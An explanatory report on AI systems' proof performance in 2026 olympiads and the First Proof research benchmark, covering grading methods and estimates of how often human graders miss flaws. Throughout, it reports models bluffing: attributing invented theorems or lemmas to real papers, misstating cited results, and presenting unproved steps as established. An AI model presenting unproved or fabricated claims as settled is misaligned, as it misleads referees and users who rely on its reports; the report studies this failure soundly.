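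On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, averaged over four attempts at each problem. Four attempts at six problems are worth 168 points, so GPT-5.5 lost about 3 points and GPT-5.4 lost about 8. A year earlier, the best average was 30%.

Three models marked each USAMO 2026 solution, with the lowest mark normally counting, and members of the MathArena team then reviewed every solution by hand. But for the two geometry problems, where many proofs ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the three models had together found every relevant fault, and they mainly checked that similar faults had received similar deductions. An unjustified step that all three models missed could therefore have gone undetected in these two problems, which make up a third of the exam.

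The first perfect scores by AI systems at the IMO followed in July 2026. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), scored 42 out of 42 points. Huawei's system Celia matched it. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that RedNote submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, and that only 7 of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

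*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) graded solutions to the same six problems, giving 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any step the argument depended on was unproved. A model other than the solution's author audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest under this rule, both in its maker's coding agent and in the AutoFyn system.

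| Competition | System | Score | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 30% | Former contestants and team-selection finalists |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 83% | Official graders |
| IMO 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | 83% | Former IMO medallists |
| Putnam 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with a search program | 86% | Official graders |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | Three models, then human reviewers |
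| IMO 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 100% | Official graders |
| IMO 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100% | A model, then three past IMO medallists |

### What graders still mark down

Failed proofs remain common among models behind the leaders. On the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 61% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. The reviewers for *Beyond Benchmarks* found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, with separate claims and lemmas where these helped. The open model Qwen3.5-397B often wrote proofs that were too short and left out important details. GLM 5, another open model, tended to write long paragraphs that were hard to break down, which makes unjustified steps easier to miss.

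Strong systems still fail on the hardest problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 IMO built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Official graders gave it full marks on Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 but only one point each on Problems 3 and 6, for a total of 30, one point above the gold threshold. The system's own model graders had scored the two failed proofs higher. The team continued the search after the contest. It produced a new solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians marked at 4 out of 7, but made no further progress on Problem 3. The weaker models in *AutoFyn Technical Report* also did not solve Problem 3 in any of 18 runs.

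Good style does not reliably separate sound proofs from failed ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, May 2026) compared models on five aspects of proof quality: how concise their proofs were, how far they avoided heavy calculation, how simple their ideas were, whether the model could find several approaches to a problem, and whether it could follow a requested one. The comparison covered only proofs that had passed a check for correctness. Including incorrect proofs would have favoured weak models, because models that failed to solve a problem often wrote proofs that looked elegant but were wrong.

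Most of the five measures were only weakly related to how often a model was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, is among the stronger models, but its solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. According to the study, proofs full of calculation are tedious to read but often omit fewer small steps, so a reader who prefers elegant proofs may be choosing the riskier ones. However, models did most of the judging, and all 382 problems had a known final answer, which makes failures easier to detect than in a pure proof problem.

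### What the scores can and cannot show

An olympiad has few problems. The IMO and USAMO each have six, and each problem is worth a sixth of the total. Using a statistical test, Petrov and colleagues could separate their top four models from the rest, except that o4-mini and Grok 3 might swap places, but they could not rank the models within either group. *Beyond Benchmarks* likewise warns against using its proof competitions to rank models, and treats them instead as a measure of the field's progress.

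The project calculates its 95% confidence intervals as p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of solutions. For GPT-5.4 on the 2026 USAMO, p is 0.952 and n is 24, which gives an estimated margin of error of almost 9 percentage points either way. Chance could easily explain GPT-5.5's 3-point lead over GPT-5.4, but not its 51-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6. The formula also treats the 24 solutions as if each were to a different problem, when there were only six problems, so it is a poor guide to how a model would do on another year's problems.

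Some of the problems may also have been in the models' training data. *Proof or Bluff?* tested its first models within hours of the problems' release, too soon for them to have trained on the problems, but o3, o4-mini and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 came out after the problems were public. To estimate the effect of familiarity in the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues compared problems from the IMO shortlist and the USAMO, which circulate widely online, with problems from less prominent competitions, many of which needed translation. The models did worse on the widely circulated problems, so difficulty matters more than familiarity, although the comparison cannot rule out some benefit from memory. The five models in *AutoFyn Technical Report* could not have trained on the 2026 IMO problems, which appeared after their training ended.

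A contest entry may have been selected from many attempts, so it is a poor guide to what a user gets from a single request. The Nemotron system began with 384 attempts at each problem and submitted one proof. During the search, it accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts from its model graders were favourable. Selecting from just a few attempts can also help a great deal. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini's success rate rose from 26% to 47% when the model wrote eight proofs for each problem and picked one by comparing them in pairs.

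The design of the search also affects scores. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that its procedure scored more than twice as high as an earlier one built on the same model, at about a tenth of the cost. The experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. The 2025 and 2026 USAMO scores, by contrast, are averages over separate attempts, so they are closer to what a user would experience.

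None of these scores is a count of bluffs. A judge who can only choose between "correct" and "incorrect" must reject a solution that makes a false claim, as Claude 3.7's solution to Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO does. The judge must also reject a solution that asserts a true claim without proof, and one that openly admits the proof is missing and so does not bluff.

Point scales can blur the same distinction. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reproduces a marking guide that awards 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. A solution with a small gap may lose one point, but one with an unjustified claim gets at most 1 point, whether the claim is true or false. The all-or-nothing rule in *AutoFyn Technical Report* is even stricter.

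The judges of the Open Proof Corpus accepted any proof that would have earned at least 5 of 7 points, so a proof could pass with a small calculation error or a missing special case that a reader could easily settle. Some of the 43% of proofs that they called correct may therefore contain a minor gap.

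## What do expert referees find in research-level proofs?

Unlike an olympiad problem, a research-level problem has no published solution when a model attempts it, and the proof may take a route the problem's setter never considered. The best evidence on how such proofs fail comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their unpublished work and release their solutions only after AI systems have tried them. In June 2026, the project rejected 19 of 39 proofs, often because the argument was missing at the hardest step. In October, the best system solved nine of ten new problems.

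### A first batch without grades

Eleven mathematicians published the first ten problems in February 2026. Each problem had come up in their research and had a proof of at most five pages. For a week, anyone could work on the problems with any AI system and as much human help as they liked. Nobody formally graded the results.

Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers soon found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done on its own. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems, and acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish in such specialised fields without expert review.

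In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt estimated that the models had together solved "maybe eight" of the problems and produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". According to the article, models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Litt's figure is one mathematician's impression, and the organisers recruited referees for the next batch.

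### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, which the organisers ran themselves. The mathematicians who set the ten problems had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, each checked by another expert. The organisers first tried candidate problems on models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, allowing half an hour per attempt. They dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published results, and the models solved none of the remaining ten. Because the organisers had filtered out easy problems, the results don't show how often a model would fail on a typical research question.

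They tested four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received each problem in a single prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours for the ten problems, with no human input. There were 39 proofs because ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 6 was lost in a technical failure.

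The organisers recruited three referees for each problem and replaced the systems' names with animal names. Two or three referees read each proof, and an editorial board turned their reports into one verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Referees disagree only about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that the author can readily correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
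| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

If a proof had an error or gap, the referees chose between minor and major revisions by asking whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, even if its writing or citations were poor. A pass in this test therefore means that the mathematics was sound or nearly so, but some passing proofs would not have been publishable.

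The first two verdicts counted as passes, and seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. ProofCouncil earned passes on six problems and Momus on one. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro earned passes on the same five problems, although the harness cost $4,799 to run and ChatGPT cost $117.

### Careful with easy steps, vague at the hard one

The referees repeatedly remarked that the systems worked out the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. The systems sometimes wrote that a key claim follows from "standard arguments", or cited papers that do not contain the claim.

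The UCLA harness's proof for Problem 9 includes the explanation "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1", which no mathematician needs. On Problem 1, the same harness proved statements that, according to the editors, no mathematician would have bothered to prove. Both proofs passed. But human authors normally leave out such obvious steps, and readers who take detail as a sign of care will put most of their trust in the parts of such a proof that were easy to get right.

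ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 8 had the same imbalance, and there it was fatal. The problem asks whether a symmetry of one mathematical structure extends to a larger structure that contains it. The referees found the writing generally clear, but the answer covered easy material at length and the crucial step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph appealed to standard arguments and cited important works that are irrelevant to the claim.

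No system passed on that problem. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who wrote it, had recorded a prediction before the test that an advanced AI system would have a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and constructing the extension, but only a 40–50% chance of verifying clearly and correctly that the construction works.

ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem leaves a key assertion unjustified. It presents the assertion as a fact from the literature and cites two sources, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the assertion was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They came up with some ideas but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions, and the editors chose rejection.

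### A quoted theorem that its source does not contain

The report labels each proof with a problem number and a letter for the system: A for ProofCouncil, B for the UCLA harness, C for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and D for Momus. Submission 4C is therefore ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4.

That problem came from Larry Guth of MIT and concerns maps that may stretch lengths but never increase the area of a surface. Such a map can turn a 1 × 4 rectangle into a 2 × 2 square by doubling the short side and halving the long one. In Guth's problem, a map of this kind wraps one four-dimensional box once over another, and the first box's shortest side is much shorter than the second's. The task is to prove that the first box must then be large in at least one of two ways, expressed as inequalities between the side lengths.

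ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially equivalent to the problem. It credited the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such statement. It then derived the desired result from the quoted theorem with almost no work.

The fault in this proof is visible only to someone who opens Guth's paper, so a reader who checks only whether each line follows from the one before will find nothing wrong. All three referees identified it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "Fair Partition Lemma" at the 2025 USAMO was the same type of bluff, an invented citation for a restatement of the problem. A year later, a much stronger model did the same with a real paper by the person who had set the problem.

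Submission 4D failed because of an error that can be found without consulting the literature. Its first page contains two inequalities about the boxes, and a referee checked what happens when both boxes grow by the same factor. If every length doubles, the left sides become 2⁴ = 16 times as large and the right sides 2⁵ = 32 times. Neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size, because enlarging or shrinking them enough will reverse it.

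### Two lemmas that contain the whole problem

Problem 3 can be stated as a question about voting. The members of a committee hold shares of the vote that add up to 1, and each member independently votes yes with probability p. On average, the yes voters hold a share of p. For which values of p is the probability that they hold at least this average share at least p, however the shares are divided? No higher bound is possible, because the probability is exactly p when one member holds the entire vote.

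Some values of p are easy to rule out:

- For p between 1/2 and 1, take two members with equal shares. Both must vote yes, and the probability of that is p², which is less than p.
- For p between 1/3 and 1/2, take three members with equal shares. At least two must vote yes, and the probability of that is 3p² − 2p³, which is also less than p.

Other values are easy to confirm. If p = 1/k for a whole number k, give each member one of k colours at random. Together the colours hold the whole vote, so at least one colour holds 1/k or more. Every colour is equally likely to do so, which means the chance for each is at least 1/k. Each member has the first colour with probability 1/k, so the members with that colour have the same distribution as the yes voters.

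The remaining values below 1/3 are the difficult ones. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a partial result on the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. They suspected that a proof for all p up to 1/3 might be about as hard as the full conjecture, which was still open after almost 40 years.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, in submissions 3B and 3C respectively, both relied on two lemmas. The first compares a committee with arbitrary shares to committees with equal shares, and the second is an estimate for equal shares. In 3C, the referees found the rest of the argument straightforward and apparently correct, so all the difficulty was in the lemmas. Both systems credited the lemmas to published work, but the referees could not find either lemma in the cited sources, and neither system gave a valid derivation.

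The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA version of the first lemma. ChatGPT's version would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is also open and which the referees thought likely to be at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. A specialist would be suspicious of a lemma that settles an open conjecture in passing, but it looks like any other citation to someone who has never heard of the conjecture.

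These two failures are not independent evidence, because the UCLA harness uses GPT-5.5 Pro as its base model. The harness's attempt cost $637 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's cost $16, but both depended on the same kind of unsupported lemma. ProofCouncil mainly used the same model, but its narrower answer passed. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, when k is at least 6, for p = 2/k. It also gave counterexamples for the values of p between 1/3 and 1, except 1/2. The referees judged this correct and new, although it leaves most values below 1/3 undecided.

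### "Almost everywhere" cited as "everywhere"

Problem 5 is about a string fixed at both ends. Random noise shakes it along its whole length, and a force pushes it upwards wherever its height is zero. A probability distribution over the string's shapes is invariant if, when the starting shape is drawn from it, the shape at every later time has the same distribution. The task is to prove or disprove that there is at most one invariant distribution.

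In submission 5C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly showed that an invariant distribution exists. To show that it is unique, the model cited a result that holds for almost every starting shape, meaning all except a set of probability zero, but stated it as if it held for every one.

Even an exception with probability zero can determine whether a process has only one invariant distribution. Consider a point between 0 and 1 that jumps at each step to a uniformly random position, except that a point at exactly 0 stays there. The uniform distribution is invariant because a uniformly random starting point has probability zero of being at 0. But a point that starts at 0 never moves, so "always at 0" is a second invariant distribution. If the point also jumped from 0, the uniform distribution would be the only one.

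In ChatGPT's text, the "key point" is a property that must hold for every starting shape, and the only support for it is the incorrect citation. The editors noted that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. A reader who looks up the source will find a real theorem on the right subject, and must then notice that its conclusion is slightly weaker than the proof needs.

ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem shows how much work the citation replaced. It used a delicate estimate of the upward force's effect to prove a property strong enough to rule out a second invariant distribution. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Its approach was new and differed from the human solution, which had taken a group of specialists four to five weeks.

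In submission 2D, Momus also applied a real theorem outside its conditions. A Möbius band is the loop formed by joining the ends of a strip after a half twist. Richard Schwartz had proved that a Möbius band made from a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he changed the question so that the material no longer behaves like paper, because some edges become shorter and others longer. Momus used the original theorem anyway, although the task in that half of the problem was to establish essentially the same bound under the new conditions.

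### A proof that goes wrong only at the end

Problem 6 starts from a tree, a network without loops, with a whole number attached to each point. The numbers define a way of multiplying combinations of the points, such as twice one point minus another. The product of a point with itself is its number, and the product of any nonzero combination with itself is positive. Exactly one point has more neighbours than its number. The task is to prove that some point is irreducible, meaning it is not the sum of two nonzero combinations a and b whose product a · b is zero or more.

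The proof takes only a few lines if some point has the number 1. Suppose that point were a + b. Its product with itself would be a · a + b · b + 2(a · b). The first two terms are positive whole numbers and the last is not negative, so the total would be at least 2, but it is 1. The general case is much harder. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who set the problem, worked on it for four to five months.

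In submission 6D, Momus listed relevant definitions, divided the proof into cases and solved an easy one. The referees found no mathematical errors until the end, but also no progress on the main difficulty. Momus then made an unjustified claim and treated the problem as solved. Someone who sampled only the earlier passages would have seen confusing but correct mathematics. Two AI systems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did prove the result.

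### Which rejected proofs admitted their gaps?

A rejected proof can still be useful if it states clearly what is missing. The verdicts in the second batch do not show which rejected proofs did this, but the editors' summaries of all 19 allow a rough count.

| What the summary reports | Proofs | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| The text admits that the solution is incomplete | 5 | 2D, 4A, 5B, 5D, 9D |
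| The text shows some awareness of an error | 1 | 4D |
| The text presents the missing step as established | 7 | 3B, 3C, 4C, 5C, 6D, 8A, 8C |
| The summary does not say | 6 | 1D, 3D, 4B, 8D, 10B, 10D |

Seven of the 13 proofs with a clear enough summary therefore contain a bluff at the decisive step. Submission 10D may be an eighth, because it rests on an invented definition of the problem's central concept and cites a paper that appeared before anyone had defined that concept in the required generality.

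Submission 4A is the best example of an honest failure. ProofCouncil made real progress on Guth's problem, clearly stated that it had not proved the main result, and reduced that result to a complicated inequality. The referees did not find the inequality promising, but they knew exactly what remained open. The editors rejected both 4A and 4C, which contained an invented theorem.

Some admissions were less clear. Submission 9D opens with a statement that it is only a partial solution, but much of the rest reads as if the solution were complete. Momus produced four of the six texts with any sign of an admission, but some of these admissions may have come from the harness's control program. Its developers reported a fault that had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model, and one sign of the fault was that the control program had inserted "Disclaimer" statements into the output.

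All four of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's rejected proofs are among the seven bluffs. OpenAI supplied the prompt, which instructed the model not to return until it had a complete proof. Four proofs are too few to separate the effect of that instruction from the model's usual behavior.

Bluffs also occur in submissions that were not rejected. In submission 10C, which received a verdict of major revisions, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a paper instead of proving the main technical result it needed, and did not explain how to apply the paper. One referee wrote that the approach works but needs significant additional argument.

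### The third batch, October 2026

The organisers tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026 on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most 12 pages. Each system again had 24 hours and no human input. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for each system. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as correct.

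| System | Base model | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Mainly GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, at a lower cost. For ProofCouncil, this comparison seems to include Problem 6 from June, which it did not answer because of a technical failure. The problems were also new, so a gain of two could partly reflect an easier set.

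Running GPT-6 Astra in a harness did not always help. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than the model did alone, but MerLean solved three fewer. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for the model alone.

Siege, which Anthropic provided, answered five of the ten problems, three of them correctly. In this batch, a missing answer scored zero, while a wrong one could score below zero. The other four systems answered all ten, so the referees read 45 proofs and judged 23 correct.

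Humanize was the first First Proof entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All ten of its proofs contained major errors, and the referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This gap is much wider than general benchmarks suggest, which put open-weight models a few months behind the leading ones, but the evidence comes from only one system and ten problems.

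In October, the most common faults among the leading systems were in citation and exposition. The referees found the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

Correct proofs can also have such faults. In the second batch, several correct answers to Problem 2 closely followed Schwartz's paper on Möbius bands without proper credit. ProofCouncil's answer even reused his labels B, T, D and H but never cited his paper. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected it immediately for this.

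A missing citation can also make an unjustified step harder to detect. In its correct answer to Problem 9 in June, ProofCouncil called some results "standard" even though they came from recent papers. It listed the right papers at the end but never cited them in the text, and the editors noted that this made the proof harder to check.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

The day after testing for the third batch ended, OpenAI published a far larger collection of proofs by an unreleased internal model, some of them on famous problems. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had ruled out zeros in any strip of this kind before.

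Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, or about two per problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, groups related papers into families. It lists 73 papers in 40 families for theoretical computer science and 50 papers in 37 families for combinatorics.

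Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI described only 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% (about 100) as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the release covers roughly one in eleven of them.

Many of the results came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more over time. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results, including the one about the zeta function, had a complete Lean proof by 10 October. They also said nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

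For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument. The repository's introduction includes a general warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning is fair, but it doesn't identify which papers have a gap, or where.

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and broke a construction that the other two relied on.

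Other results in the release have similar dependencies. One 62-page paper presents a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other results from the same release that were still unconfirmed on 10 October, so a referee could approve all 62 pages without knowing whether the theorem was proved.

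Leech and colleagues counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, and they regard such repairs as normal for mathematics at this level. The withdrawals and repairs affected 17 items, or about 2% of the manuscripts if each repair concerned one paper. This is a lower limit on the share with errors, because nobody could have refereed the whole collection in four days. Reading every manuscript once would take about 6,000 to 7,000 hours at the eight to ten hours per paper that Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported.

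The 2% also can't be compared with the rejection rate in First Proof. OpenAI chose which results to publish from about 4,000 attempts, while First Proof's referees read everything the systems submitted.

Within days, some mathematicians found much to admire in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote that one of his techniques appears in two "deeply creative" solutions, to problems he considered as far apart as could be. The site collected such comments as a snapshot of gut feeling, and they do not replace referees' reports.

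## How often do human graders miss an unjustified step?

A grader's miss rate is the share of incorrect proofs that the grader accepts as correct. The best data suggest a miss rate of about 9% for people marking competition proofs by 2025 models, but the true figure may well be higher. No comparable estimate exists for research-level proofs, which take experts far longer to check.

The rate is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing which proofs are incorrect. Final-answer benchmarks have an answer key, but for a proof the graders' verdict is usually the only standard. If a grader overlooks a fault, the proof is recorded as correct and the miss isn't counted.

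Tests of proof-checking software have the same problem. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built one test from 16 First Proof submissions in which referees identified 24 errors, and another from 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. When software flags some other step in one of these papers, it may have raised a false alarm or found an error that nobody has noticed. The study counts every such flag as a false alarm, so it treats its false-alarm count as an upper limit.

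### Double grading in the Open Proof Corpus

Having a second person grade a proof can reveal some of the errors the first grader missed. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges mark about 10% of the 5,062 proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, and the two verdicts agreed in 90.4% of cases. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors one judge had overlooked, rather than misunderstandings or ambiguous instructions.

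The agreement rate gives an estimate of how often a single judge is wrong. Let p be the probability of a wrong verdict, and suppose that it is the same for every proof and that the judges err independently. Two judges agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p². Therefore

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

This gives p(1 − p) = 0.048, which has the solutions p ≈ 0.05 and p ≈ 0.95. The second would mean the judges are nearly always wrong, so Dekoninck and colleagues put the error rate at 5%.

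Their formula treats a judge as equally likely to reject a sound proof and to accept a faulty one. The coordinator's finding suggests that accepting a faulty proof is the more common mistake. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, uses their figures but assumes that judges make only that mistake.

Suppose judges accept every correct proof and miss the fault in an incorrect one with probability m. They can then disagree only about incorrect proofs, and they do so when exactly one of them misses the fault, which has probability 2m(1 − m). The judges found 57% of the proofs in the corpus incorrect, so

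0.096 = 0.57 × 2m(1 − m).

This gives m(1 − m) ≈ 0.084 and a miss rate of about 9%. Out of 1,000 proofs, a single judge would accept all 430 correct ones and about 53 of the 570 incorrect ones. About 11% of the accepted proofs would therefore be wrong.

The 5% and the 9% both imply about five wrong verdicts per 100 proofs, but in the 9% calculation all five are incorrect proofs that judges accepted. The 11% matters most to someone who relies on a proof because a judge approved it.

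Under this assumption, the 57% is slightly too low because it leaves out the incorrect proofs that judges accepted. Correcting for this raises the share of incorrect proofs to 62%, lowers the miss rate to about 8%, and raises the share of accepted proofs that are wrong to 12%.

Chance matters more, because only about 500 proofs were graded twice. That gives the agreement rate a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points, so the miss rate could be from about 7% to 12%. About a fifth of the double grading also seems to date from a pilot phase, when the team was still refining the instructions. On the other hand, judges could decline to grade a proof they found too complex or convoluted, so the figures probably leave out some of the proofs in which a fault would be easiest to miss.

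### When both graders miss the same fault

Both calculations assume that the two judges miss faults independently. In practice, some faults are harder to see than others, and two careful readers could easily both miss one like DeepSeek-R1's reversed inequality.

Suppose 370 of the 570 incorrect proofs have obvious faults that every judge sees, and the other 200 have subtle faults that each judge misses 40% of the time. Agreement would still be 90.4%, but the miss rate would be higher.

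| Out of 1,000 proofs, 570 of them incorrect | All faults equally visible | 370 obvious faults, 200 subtle ones |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges see the fault | 469 | 442 |
| Only one judge sees it | 96 | 96 |
| Neither judge sees it | 5 | 32 |
| Miss rate of a single judge | 9% | 14% |
| Wrong proofs among those a single judge accepts | 11% | 16% |

The split into 370 and 200 is invented, and the agreement data give no reason to prefer either column. The data also put no upper limit on how often graders miss an unjustified step. If every judge misses a well-hidden fault, they all agree about the proof, so adding more such proofs would make the grading look more consistent.

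### Agreement among First Proof's referees

For each of the 39 proofs in First Proof's second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues published an editors' summary of the referees' reports. None of the summaries describes one referee accepting the mathematics while another finds it wrong.

The referees disagreed about how serious some faults were, as in their debate over ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8. One referee placed ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 10 between rejection and major revisions. Both referees thought ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 1 was correct, but one asked for minor revisions and the other found it essentially flawless. That second referee did notice that a passage outlining the strategy was misleading or even false, but no later step depended on it.

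If these referees had disagreed about correctness as often as the judges of the Open Proof Corpus, the chance of no disagreements across 39 proofs would have been only about 2%. But the corpus's disagreement rate came from comparing separate verdicts, whereas First Proof's referees met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions. The organisers told them to use these conversations only for clarification and to make their own judgements. Still, if one referee resolved another's doubt in conversation, the editors' summary might not have mentioned it.

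One doubt that did appear in a summary turned out to be unfounded. A referee marked a step in the UCLA harness's answer to Problem 2 as unclear, but further analysis showed that it follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

The first batch of problems had no formal refereeing. Scientific American reports that Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia seemed to have solved six of the ten, but that experts disagreed about one of the six proofs.

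The headline results of the third batch can hide such splits. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, two or three referees again read each submission, which passed if their average score was at least 0.5. A submission given 1 by one referee and 0 by another would pass, just like one given 0.5 by both.

### Errors that no human expert would make

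Solutions to First Proof's first batch of problems were hard to vet, partly because of how the project was organised. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the project had no funding and that mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board.

The errors were also unfamiliar. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that some mistakes seem almost impossible for a person who understands the terms involved. A mathematician who uses a specialised term correctly has usually spent years learning the subject, and colleagues reasonably assume that this person knows its basic facts. A model can use the term correctly and still get a basic fact wrong, so a referee who makes the usual assumption may skip the faulty line.

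Some of these errors are easy to spot. Momus's answer to Problem 9 of the second batch referred to evaluating a "ring at a vector space", which is meaningless, and all three referees rejected the proof. Errors are dangerous when the sentence makes sense, as when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an "almost everywhere" result as if it held everywhere.

Good writing used to be a useful signal of good mathematics too. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao argues that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. Editors and referees could use such clues to decide quickly which papers deserved close reading. Now they must either read more papers closely or take more on trust.

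### How long checking takes

For the second batch, 30 referees spent two days on 39 proofs of at most 12 pages each. Each proof received two or three reports, so referees had on average between half and three-quarters of a day per report. In October, another 30 experts spent two days on 45 proofs. Problem-setters had already supplied human solutions for comparison, which referees of a new result wouldn't have.

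Correct proofs can take as long to check as wrong ones. Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that mathematicians needed hours to decipher them, and that Abouzaid considers the difficulty of checking one of the main findings of the second batch.

The referees' comments show that unclear writing took up some of their time. One referee rated the UCLA harness's proof for Problem 6 as essentially flawless but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because it mixed technical arguments together without explaining their purpose. The same harness's answer to Problem 7 used "admissible" throughout without defining it, so the referees had to work out a meaning before they could judge the proof correct.

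Repairs take even longer. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10 followed a correct approach, but a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical future AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them completely correct. A mathematician checking them would spend nearly all the time on sound work and might still miss the one flawed paper. Refereeing each day's output would take 800 to 1,000 hours at the eight to ten hours per paper that Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported. If the referees missed 9% of flawed papers, a flawed paper would get through about once every 11 days.

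In its third batch, First Proof gave negative scores to wrong answers but not to blank or openly partial ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. Anthropic's Siege left five problems unanswered, which spared the referees 10 to 15 reports.

### Errors that surface after experts have approved the work

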